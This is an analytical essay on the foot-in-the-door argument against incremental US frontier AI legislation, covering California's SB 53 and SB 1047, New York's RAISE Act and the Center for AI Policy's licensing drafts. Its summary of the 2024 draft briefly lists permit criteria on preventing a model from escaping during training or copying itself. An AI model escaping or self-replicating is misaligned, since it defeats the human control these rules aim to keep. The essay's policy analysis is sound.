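# The foot-in-the-door argument against incremental frontier AI bills

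## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

The foot-in-the-door argument holds that a legislature should reject a modest AI bill because passing it makes much stricter control more likely, whatever the bill itself requires. Since 2023, American lawmakers have proposed a series of bills on frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their day, which statutes usually define by the computing power or money used to train them. Some of these bills would require fairly little of frontier developers, the companies that train such models. A developer might have to publish a safety plan, report serious accidents, and perhaps test a model before release. Opponents have often attacked these modest bills for what might follow, such as government licences, emergency powers to halt AI systems, or criminal penalties.

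In its strongest form, the argument is that even someone who thinks the proposed bill is harmless or mildly useful can have good reason to vote against it, because other people will decide what comes next. If licensing would do great damage and the bill would do only a little good, a small increase in the chance of licensing is enough to outweigh the bill's benefit. The argument doesn't require a conspiracy or a logical link between the two measures.

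Opposition to California's SB 53, a bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents, is a clear example of the argument. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a column for the news site Semafor published shortly before the legislature's vote in September 2025, Albergotti (2025) described the bill as more modest than the one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and reported that AI companies still opposed it as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the state's 1970 environmental review law, looked at first like a simple requirement but, according to Albergotti, ended up tying California up in long lawsuits. The comparison is slightly off, since CEQA's burden grew through litigation under a single statute, whereas the foot-in-the-door argument usually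 predicts a second, harsher statute. Anthropic backed the bill, arguing that it would formalize what AI companies already did and stop competition from eroding those practices.

### The range of controls

"Stricter" needs a scale. The controls in American proposals run roughly as follows, from weakest to strictest.

| Control | What a frontier developer must do |
|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Write down how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish the document and follow it |
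| Incident reports | Tell a public agency about specified accidents or losses of control by a deadline |
| Testing | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, or let the government do so |
| Outside audit | Let an independent body check its models or its compliance |
| Licensing | Get government permission before training or releasing a model |
| Shutdown powers | Stop training or use, or surrender models or hardware, when officials order it |
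| Prohibition | Refrain from building the specified kind of system at all |

The important change in the table comes at licensing, where officials begin to decide, at least some of the time, whether a model can be released. In the rows above it, the developer still decides. A testing bill amounts to licensing, even if it never uses the word "licence", when officials set a pass mark and forbid the release of models that miss it.

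California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act that December. Both belong near the weak end of the range. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that neither law explicitly requires specific tests. The New York law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with its Department of Financial Services. This is a condition on doing business, like a licence, but it is less strict than it looks because the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and officials do not have to judge any model.

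### Three claims in one

People who make the foot-in-the-door argument tend not to distinguish three claims. The intention claim is that the bill's backers want licensing or a shutdown later. The text claim is that the bill contains provisions that allow control to widen, such as adjustable thresholds or a new regulator. The causal claim is that passing the bill makes stricter control more likely later. The argument depends on the causal claim, and the other two matter mostly as evidence for it.

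Backers' drafts, speeches and strategy papers can settle the intention claim. One clear example is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (RAAIA), model legislation for a licensing regime that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in 2024. But coalitions usually include less committed members, so one group's draft is weak evidence of what a bill's sponsor wants. It is even weaker evidence of what a company wants if the company supports the bill because it already complies.

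Testing the text claim requires a careful reading of the statute. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature, which would have to enact them, while New York's law, as Gluck noted, gives regulators direct rulemaking authority. The text claim therefore has more force against the New York law. Changing a threshold can also loosen a law, as opponents would like. Both statutes cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and raising that number would release companies from the rules.

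The causal claim is the hardest to establish because establishing it requires comparing what happens with the bill to what would happen without it, and researchers can observe only one of the two.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Law professor Eugene Volokh gives an example from American gun politics in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), a study of how one legal decision makes another more likely. Pete Shields, founder of the group that became Handgun Control, Inc., openly described gun registration as a preliminary step to prohibition. His statement is about as strong as evidence of intention gets, yet he never explained exactly how registration would lead to prohibition.

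Another of Volokh's cases points the opposite way. In 1993 an official of the regional health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission's concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The official may have been sincere, but a commission's members and their views change, so an honest statement of its aims is a poor guide to what later members will do. The order of events also doesn't prove that the earlier measure caused the later one, since attitudes to smoking were hardening across the country in those years.

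### How a small law can lead to a larger one

Volokh considers a slope slippery whenever one decision, A, has the effect of "materially increasing the probability" that other people will make a second decision, B, which a supporter of A may dread. This is the general form of the causal claim. The old reply that one can always draw a line between A and B does not answer it, because the claim depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw that line.

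One way A can lead to B is by making B cheaper. Volokh illustrates this with hypothetical figures for police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of the public want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60% want cameras with both, but 30% of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the price. A proposal for plain cameras wins with 56%, because those who want more will vote for less. The full version would have got only 42% if proposed at the start. Once the city has bought the cameras, their price is no longer an objection, and the upgrade passes with 60%. The moderates who voted for plain cameras have helped bring about the outcome they liked least, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

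An AI transparency bill has a somewhat similar structure. An office that already receives safety plans knows who the developers are and employs people who can read the documents, so a licensing regime would be cheaper to add. The policy writer Dean Ball made a version of this argument in 2024, about a regulator that grows. The saving is only partial, though, because much of the burden of licensing AI would fall on developers as delayed and lost releases, and a disclosure law does nothing to reduce that. In the camera example, the hardware was the main obstacle.

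Laws can also change attitudes. A person who knows nothing about peyote may conclude that it is probably dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts. Volokh conjectured that laws are more likely to have this effect when people hold no strong views and when the subject seems to call for expertise, though he called the idea unproven. Frontier AI fits that description better than guns or abortion do.

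People tolerate small changes because they pay little attention to them. Voters have little time for minor bills, reporters would rather cover the first step in a series than the sixth, and nobody likes to look like an extremist for opposing something minor. Supporters can then present each extension as closing a loophole.

Shifts in political power are more tangible. Employees of a new agency have a stake in its growth, and a new industry can spend money on lobbying. For AI, the most likely beneficiaries would be firms that sell audits and evaluations, which gain from every rule that requires their services.

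Finally, momentum arises because legislators do not know how strong a movement is and judge it by its last result. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a representative, said that the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on Congress was broken. Gun control supporters expected further wins that had looked out of reach.

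Momentum is also the most direct way that backers' intentions affect whether one bill leads to another. Movements rarely disband after a victory, because they have staff, donors and further demands. Volokh thought a modest measure was more likely to lead to a broader one when the movement's leaders already publicly supported the broader measure, or when the modest one could not plausibly achieve the movement's stated goals. In those cases, voters who lack time to study a bill may reasonably start from a presumption against it, though a bill that is clearly very good on its own terms should overcome that presumption.

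Of six possible routes from gun registration to gun confiscation, Volokh found only two fairly plausible, and both depend on registration making confiscation cheaper or legally easier. Registration might also make confiscation less likely, by energizing gun-rights groups or by proving so useless or intrusive that voters turn against gun control generally. Something like the first reaction followed SB 53. According to Albergotti, the White House treated it as another reason to push for preemption, a federal block on state AI rules. Volokh did not offer case studies as proof, because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the later one would have come anyway.

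### What climate policy shows

Climate researchers have studied the same process from the perspective of people who want it to happen. They call it policy sequencing, which means adopting weaker measures first so that stricter ones become feasible. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) say that proving it worked requires showing that a barrier stood in the way of the stricter policy, that the earlier policy helped remove the barrier in an identifiable way, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They acknowledge that such causal links are very hard to establish rigorously. Opponents who predict that an AI bill will lead to stricter ones need to show the same three things.

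The broadest evidence comes from *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022), which compares when large economies adopted eight types of climate policy. Among 15 countries with a national carbon price, 12 tended to adopt pricing only after every other type, and the move from other policies to pricing took between 5 and 18 years on average. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year also had markedly more climate policies than countries that did not.

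That pattern looks like a foot in the door, but the researchers did not claim that the relationship was necessarily causal, and it weakened when they controlled for differences between countries. A government already planning a carbon price may also pass milder measures first to make the price easier to introduce, in which case the plan explains both. The ordering also comes only from countries that reached the last step, so it doesn't show how often countries take the early steps and stop there. An opponent of a modest AI bill would most want to know that figure.

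Ratcheting up a climate policy is "by no means an automatism", according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) uses documents and 19 expert interviews to trace two European Union policies that had similar starting dates but different outcomes. The emissions trading scheme began in the 2000s with modest targets and almost entirely free allowances, and governments later tightened it. The renewable energy directive gained binding national targets in 2009, ran into a backlash over high costs in several member states, and lost those targets in the 2018 reform. The trading scheme was cheap at the start, and its design let policymakers compensate industries and governments that resisted.

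It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AI. According to Meckling's *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, the early policies of climate leaders such as California helped by building economic interest groups in favour of decarbonization and cutting the cost of clean technology. Subsidies for solar power create solar companies, which then lobby. A duty to publish a safety plan creates no comparable industry and does not make safe models cheaper to build. But a disclosure law is cheap, and the European comparison suggests that cheap first steps last longer than expensive ones.

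### Two points, not twelve

Opponents have to show how much passing a bill raises the chance of stricter regulation later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a licensing regime within ten years is 10% if a transparency bill fails and 12% if it passes. The bill then adds two percentage points, and an opponent who attributes the whole 12% to the bill overstates its effect sixfold. If licensing would do 100 units of harm, the bill's expected harm through licensing is 2 units. The bill is therefore still worth passing if it does 3 units of good on its own, but not if it does only 1.

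Passing a modest measure can also make a harsher one less likely. Volokh noted that blocking the modest measure may help bring about the harsher one if voters come to resent the obstinacy of the side that blocked it. With AI, the obvious trigger would be a serious accident in a state with no AI rules.

The same invented figures can include that possibility. Suppose that without the bill, the chance of licensing is 40% if an accident happens and 2.5% if none does. With the bill, the chance after an accident falls to 30%, because legislators have something to tighten short of licensing. The chance without an accident rises to 7.5%, because an agency now exists and its supporters have momentum. If the chance of an accident is 20%, the total chance of licensing is 10% without the bill and 12% with it, as above. If the chance of an accident is 40%, the totals are 17.5% without the bill and 16.5%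 with it, so the bill makes licensing slightly less likely. The bill makes no difference to the total when the chance of an accident is one in three. Two people could therefore agree on every political mechanism and still disagree about the bill, because one of them thinks an accident is more likely.

Real estimates of this kind would be guesses, but the example shows what to look for when a stricter proposal follows a modest law. The causal claim is stronger if the new proposal relies on the earlier law's agency or definitions, or wins over legislators who opposed such control before the first law passed. The claim is weaker if similar proposals appear in places that never passed a modest law, if the same people were already making such proposals before the law passed, or if an accident explains the change better.

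## Licensing proposals from 2023 to spring 2024

On 16 May 2023, more than two years before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became one of the first people to ask Congress for AI licensing. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee: "I would form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale". The agency could also take a licence away, according to *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, in the newsletter Understanding AI. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Altman said more tentatively that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. Both versions go well beyond a testing bill, because a company would need permission to build a model as well as to release it.

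Three Democratic senators, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, testified to the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body to check how people use AI and to license AI software, according to a later account by CSET.

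In September 2023 Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, the leaders of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Its first item called for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to apply for a licence, manage their risks and accept audits. Inside Privacy (2023), a legal blog, reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year.

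No such bill appeared that year or the next. In autumn 2025 the same senators introduced one that would put the Department of Energy in charge of approving advanced models before release. Biometric Update, a trade news site, noted that the energy secretary would also have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent oversight framework to Congress, based on the programme's test results. The bill is a very direct case of the text claim because it would order officials to propose further legislation. It is poor evidence that state transparency laws cause licensing, though, because its sponsors had wanted licensing since 2023.

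Safety groups were just as open about their goals. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, which drafted the RAAIA, welcomed the senators' plan to license models like GPT-4 and urged lawmakers to enact it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that people will lose control of advanced AI, wanted far more than licensing, which lets models through once their makers meet the conditions. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and by 2024 the institute described its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere.

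Opponents of later bills therefore had direct evidence that some people in the debate wanted licences or a shutdown. But the same record weakens the idea that modest bills put licensing on the agenda, because it was already there, with support from both parties and from the best-known company in the field.

OpenAI's support for licensing also did not last. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier request for a licensing agency with his new call for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require testing before release but leave the release decision with the developer, whatever the results. This shift limits how well the 2023 statements can predict what companies will accept next.

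### The 2024 draft and the people behind it

The fullest licensing proposal of the period came from the Center for AI Policy. Four volunteers with no political experience started the group in June 2023, and it hired its first professionals that winter. One of those hires, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote and edited its model legislation, a complete bill that the group hoped a legislator would introduce or borrow from. He also became its executive director.

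The group's money came from donors worried about catastrophic risks from AI, though the public record on individual gifts is patchy. Borderlon, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had each registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Borderlon named two funders of the pair, Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, but did not say which funded which group. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, pays for the first, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, supports the second. Critics said the safety lobbying was meant to raise barriers to smaller AI firms and draw attention away from job losses and discrimination.

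The Center for AI Policy posted the RAAIA on its website in March 2024 and formally announced it on 9 April. In the group's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk alone, and that the government must be ready to intervene quickly in an AI emergency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours regulating frontier AI, went through the draft clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024) and quoted much of the disputed wording.

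#### An agency and four tiers

The draft would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. To attract technical staff, the agency could pay 150% of the usual base salary for many posts.

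What a developer owed this agency depended on four tiers.

| Tier | Initial definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, and no criterion for a higher tier | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
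| Extremely high concern | The agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The medium tier began at 10^24 operations of training compute, a hundredth of the threshold in the later California and New York laws. Its duties were light, but a model could move into the stricter tier, which required permits, during training. For example, if a company registered a plan for a run somewhat above 10^24 operations and its model scored 80% on one of the draft's listed benchmarks in the fourth month, the company would have had to stop training and report the result. The model would have moved into the permit tier without a decision by any legislator or official.

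For the top tier, the agency was to consider whether a system came with mathematical proof that it was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably do what its makers intended, and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. Mowshowitz thought no system powerful enough for this tier could pass these tests with current methods, so the tier would in effect ban such systems until the science improved. The draft's controls thus ranged from no duties to something close to prohibition, and a developer could move up that range under a single statute.

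#### Permits for hardware, training, weights and release

A high-concern system would have needed separate permits for its hardware, its training run, possession of its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and its deployment. A hardware permit covered a particular collection of machines, and a company that substantially expanded the collection had to apply again. A training permit covered one system with the features its developer had declared in advance. A deployment permit covered one version of a model and one set of users. A grandfather clause would have let existing systems remain in place.

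The agency would have picked three judges from its staff at random to review each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The judges could have approved it, refused it, attached conditions or asked for revisions. A company that lost could have gone to an appeal board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts.

The judges would have scored applications against published criteria. For a training permit, these included the maximum capabilities the developer intended, the reasons for thinking them safe, the plan for detecting and responding to surprises, and protection against the model escaping during training. For deployment, they included evidence of alignment, a way to trace use, and a plan to monitor the system and shut it down. The criteria also covered the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry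 out its plans.

That last item gives officials wide discretion. A developer could comply with every rule and still lose because the judges did not trust it. Mowshowitz, though a supporter, was uneasy about this and pointed out that a company might spend a fortune on a model without being able to predict whether it could release it. But purely mechanical rules would have to be stricter to catch a developer determined to game them.

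Supporters of the draft stressed its exemptions. Weather forecasting, fraud detection, self-driving cars and other specialized systems would have qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages. For models whose weights anyone can download, the draft required officials to weigh benefits as well as risks and barred automatic refusals. Mowshowitz doubted that these provisions would help open models much. By his count, an open model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, because its developer cannot trace users, prevent modification or switch it off once the weights are public. On this reading, the draft would have amounted to a ban on open high-concern models despite its rule against automatic refusals.

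Besides the hardware permit, the proposal included a section that would have had the agency track high-performance AI chips. Owners applying for a permit would have had to show how they vetted customers and protected the machines against hacking and theft. Mowshowitz complained that the tracking section needed to be more specific about which chips it covered.

#### Lawsuits and prison

Developers would have owed a duty of care, and both victims and the government could have sued them. Liability would have been strict, so victims would not have had to prove negligence, and joint and several, so a victim could have recovered the full loss from any one responsible party. Courts could have added punitive damages. A developer could not have escaped liability by showing that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour, though the draft made an exception for some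 honest errors.

The felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison. They covered ignoring an emergency order, training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, and lying in an application. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying was a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison. Skipping the application was therefore a lesser crime than going ahead after a refusal, which Mowshowitz thought a bad incentive. All the felonies required some form of knowledge or intent, so an honest mistake would not have been a felony. Still, these penalties went far beyond requirements to publish safety plans or report incidents, and critics of later bills had reason to mention them when describing what some advocates wanted.

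#### Easier to tighten than to loosen

Several clauses would have given the agency more freedom to tighten its rules than to relax them. Each September, its head would have reviewed the thresholds for high concern and corrected any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz noticed that the agency was not required to correct thresholds that had become unnecessary.

The RAAIA's rules on court review also favored stricter regulation. Normally, a company that thinks a regulation unreasonable can ask a judge to strike it down as arbitrary. Under the RAAIA, if a regulation made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter, a judge could weaken it or set it aside only with "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risks or that the agency had exceeded its authority. To meet the first test, the company would have had to come close to proving the safety of systems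 that the agency had classed as dangerous because nobody fully understood them. A regulation that loosened a standard got no such protection.

The draft would also have weakened Congress's control over the agency. The agency could have skipped the usual 60-day wait before a major regulation takes effect if it judged delay too risky. When Congress votes down a regulation, an agency normally can't issue substantially the same one again, but this agency could have done so after changing one material threshold or consequence by 20%. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the draft, called that rule "shenanigans" and wanted it removed. Another clause would have required courts to read the act broadly. It was meant to keep courts from applying the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court refuses to let agencies settle very important matters without clear permission from Congress.

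The text claim is therefore true of the RAAIA in a strong form, since a future administration could have greatly widened control without asking Congress. The drafters' reason was that AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and a threshold that makes sense one year may be useless the next. That explains why the agency needed to move quickly, but not why tightening the rules should be easier than loosening them. The asymmetry makes sense only if wrongly releasing a model is much worse than wrongly holding one up, which both the drafters and Mowshowitz believed.

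#### Who could act in an emergency

The President could have declared an emergency of up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could have extended it. The government could then have suspended permits, halted work on frontier AI, seized weights, restricted access to hardware, imposed a general moratorium, or taken any other step within the scheme of the act that the head of the agency thought necessary. The agency could also have acted first, using emergency powers without presidential approval. The director put the limit on doing so at two months in Green-Lowe (2024), *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, a reply to the critic Neil Chilson, who had said six.

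These are shutdown powers. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, the legal term for making people get permission before they speak or publish. Green-Lowe defended the emergency section by arguing that the government would intervene in a real crisis whatever the law was, and that without a plan it might hesitate over what it was allowed to do, or overreact to a minor threat by nationalizing the whole industry. That is a reasonable argument for settling emergency powers in advance, but a weaker one for powers as wide as these.

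### A bill with no sponsor

No member of Congress introduced the RAAIA. Mowshowitz had thought its publication made this kind of framework much more likely, which was too optimistic, judging by Congress's record since then. But the Center for AI Policy was open to partial adoption. In its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), it invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text and offered to adapt portions to each office's needs.

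On the same page, the group said the RAAIA corresponded to Line of Effort 4 of an action plan from Gladstone AI, a consultancy, though the group did not agree with every suggestion in Gladstone's 284-page report. The plan, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), *Defense in Depth*, was written for the State Department, which did not endorse its contents. Under Line of Effort 4, Congress would set up a licensing agency, also called the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and define criminal and civil liability and emergency powers.

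Harris and colleagues proposed licensing as a late step in a sequence. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would start with export controls, an observatory to monitor advanced AI and mandatory interim safeguards for developers. Officials would use the time gained to build basic oversight and "strengthen U.S. government capacity for later stages". Congress would enact licensing after four years or more, and an international regime would follow.

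The plan sets out in advance the kind of policy sequencing that climate researchers describe, and opponents could fairly cite it as a plan to start smaller and end with licences. It matches the bills they were fighting less well. Its first stage was already mandatory and ran through federal agencies, with controls on the chip supply chain, and it included no state law requiring companies to publish safety plans. The plan's numerical thresholds were also only examples of how regulators might reason, intended for officials to replace with their own.

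### Smaller requests, and a second draft

On 8 July 2024 Green-Lowe's letter urged Congress to pass the RAAIA swiftly. Sixteen days later the same group, the Center for AI Policy, published a much milder plan. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) acknowledged that an election year left little room for major legislation and offered three proposals that the group thought could win consensus. They covered cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, but not licensing.

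The group was still asking for licensing, and in the same month it also publicly asked for smaller measures that it might get. Volokh's warning about movements whose leaders openly back a broader measure applies here. But whistleblower protection does not obviously make licensing cheaper or easier to pass, and a group that expects to lose on its main demand has a reason to pursue smaller ones for their own sake.

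In April 2025 the group released a heavily revised second draft, the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe described it as a more Republican-friendly scheme that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

| | 2024 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Reporting from 10^24 operations; permits for high-concern systems | The largest general-purpose systems; developers who spend less than $1 billion on training exempt |
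| Permission | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment permits |
| First judge of safety | Panels of three agency judges | Independent private auditors |
| Government's role | Scores and decides each application | Reviews the audit, may demand more safeguards, may withhold the permit |
| Hardware | Permits and tracking of high-performance chips | Security and customer checks at the largest data centres; reports from wholesalers selling at least 100 AI chips in a quarter |
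| Private lawsuits | Broad, with strict liability and possible punitive damages | For groups that have suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergency powers | Up to a general moratorium | Kept, with procedures and compensation for innocent parties |

In its 2025 announcement, the Center for AI Policy presented independent testing and certification as the core of the bill. Its list of main provisions did not include criminal liability, which had been on the list in its 2024 announcement.

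The second draft is narrower, gives officials less to decide, and drops the first draft's most intrusive requirement, permission to train. It is still a licensing regime, because developers could not decide on their own to release a covered model. They would need a permit from a new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration.

This shift is awkward for both sides. The group asked for less after a year of talking to Congress, which does not fit the claim that advocates ask for more each time. But the shift also shows that backers can describe a bill as a testing bill even though it still includes the power to block release.

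In its *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called the new draft "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival, and admitted that it was ambitious by the standards of Congress. It invited offices to split off a small portion of the bill, adding that "Every step toward these policies is a step in the right direction". Of everything the group published, this comes closest to what opponents suspected. The group valued partial measures at least partly as steps towards licensing, though it would probably have valued many of them anyway. The sentence does not explain how one step would bring about the next.

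### How the director explained the strategy

Green-Lowe added to that account in the spring of 2025, in a public fundraising appeal and the discussion that followed. Asked why the group did not campaign for a ban on superintelligence research, Green-Lowe said its proposals were already as strong as they could be without losing the attention of Congress. According to Green-Lowe, congressional staff responded to talk of a ban with blank stares and quickly ended the meeting, but invited the group back when it talked about mandatory audits.

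Green-Lowe wrote that a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one. The group saw no way to help bring a moratorium about and did not advocate a pause, but it wanted the government to be able to impose one. If officials decided tomorrow to enforce a moratorium, they would not know who owned the advanced chips or who was leasing the data centres, and they would need at least several months to hire experts and agree on standards. The model bill would have started that work early, which Green-Lowe presented as an advantage for people who favour a moratorium.

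Here an advocate describes the mechanism that Volokh illustrated with street cameras, in which one measure makes a harsher one cheaper. The claim is plausible for this bill, which would have required collecting data on chips and hiring analysts to study it. It applies only weakly to a law like SB 53, because an agency that receives safety plans and incident reports learns a lot about a few large developers but very little about where the chips are.

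Green-Lowe later wrote that the group's strategy was primarily to have legislation ready, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis. The group urged Congress to pass the bill at once but was not especially optimistic that Congress would. On this account, strict control would come after an accident, when legislators look for a text they can use. It would not require a modest law first, so defeating every transparency bill would not rule it out.

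Green-Lowe also gave an example of a modest step that made further steps harder. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked companies to report the results of safety tests but left them free to release models that seemed risky. Green-Lowe thought that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly without further laws, and that going around Congress tended to undermine the effort to pass them. Republicans came to oppose the policy partly because it was Biden's, and President Trump repealed the order. Green-Lowe was criticizing action through one party, so the example doesn't show that a bipartisan statute would have had the same effect. It is still unusual because it comes from someone who wanted further regulation.

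The group did try to strengthen other people's bills, and three senior congressional offices accepted its edits to their legislation. The edits it described as typical would have given a safety office more power, protected its officials' financial independence or given new powers to an agency able to use them. An advocate's larger aims can get into a modest bill this way, so such provisions are relevant to assessing the text claim. Green-Lowe would not name the offices, and none of the bills passed.

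The group had little confidence in state laws because it expected the federal government to override them if the stakes grew high enough. It focused on Congress, partly because Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. Opponents of AI bills worry about that permanence. Because the group focused on Congress, its plans provide only limited evidence about the California and New York laws, which came from other sponsors and coalitions.

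By then the Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and had never employed more than ten people full time. Its usual donors had declined to renew their support, and its director, Green-Lowe, warned that it would close within 30 days without new money. He blamed funders' preference for research, estimating that three people researched American AI governance for every one who lobbied for it. Some potential donors suspected that the funders had heard doubts about the group. The appeal did not raise enough, and the group shut down in 2025.

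## Spring 2024: SB 1047 read alongside the advocacy draft

While the Center for AI Policy looked for a congressional sponsor for the RAAIA, a milder bill moved quickly through the California legislature. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The RAAIA had gone online in March, so anyone who suspected that SB 1047 was a first step toward stricter regulation could now cite the draft as an example of what might follow.

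### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 was a testing bill with some heavier requirements. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained with enough computing power to match the performance expected from a model of that scale in 2024. No company had yet released a model that large.

Under SB 1047, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one, even after outside experts had modified it. A hazardous capability made certain disasters much easier to cause, including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

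A developer that made the determination certified it to the state under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most further duties. Otherwise, the developer could still train the model, but it needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol with specified tests, and the ability to shut the model down. It also could not train or release the model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

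Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and they too had to be able to shut the work down. Officials could not shut down a model themselves, but the attorney general could sue, and a court could order a developer to stop or delete one. Penalties ran up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The April text allowed injunctions and deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but a separate paragraph allowed orders for a full shutdown without that limit.

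A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' certifications, advised the attorney general and written guidance. The April version of the bill required developers to implement that guidance, which could include "more specific requirements" on their duties under the statute. The office could therefore have added to the law's requirements without another vote in the legislature, which is good support for the text claim.

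The bill changed a good deal in June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments (*SB 1047*, 2024). Fine-tuning, which appears in the table, is further training of an existing model.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; also covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
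| Who could move the compute thresholds | The legislature | The Division, by regulation, from 2027 |
| The Division's guidance | Developers had to implement it | Developers had to consider it |
| Main safety assessment | Before training | Before release |
| Outside auditors | Accreditation available, certificate optional | Certificate required before release from 2028 |

The Division lost its power to issue binding guidance and gained power over which models the law covered, though only the legislature could lower the $100 million floor. The committee also dropped the pre-training determination, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption". Critics had complained that nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet, and the committee agreed that the provision was confusing. Without the exemption, every developer of a covered model owed the full set of duties.

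### The licensing charge

The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Amazon and Apple, responded to the bill with a release that described it as requiring AI licensing. Eric He's Politico analysis, *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (2024), linked to the release and reported that the group called the bill a "blow to competition".

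The group's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March suggests the reasoning behind the charge, although it does not use the word "licence". Chamber of Progress (2024) pointed out that developers had to make the safety determination before training, when nobody can know what a model will be able to do, and had to allow for later changes by third parties. The group concluded that a positive determination was "effectively impossible" and that the bill would therefore halt the development of covered models, which it called the bill's "transparent aim".

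The complaint about timing was fair, but it does not support the conclusion. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model with safeguards. The bill barred training where an unreasonable risk remained, but the developer judged whether one did, and officials who disagreed had to go to court.

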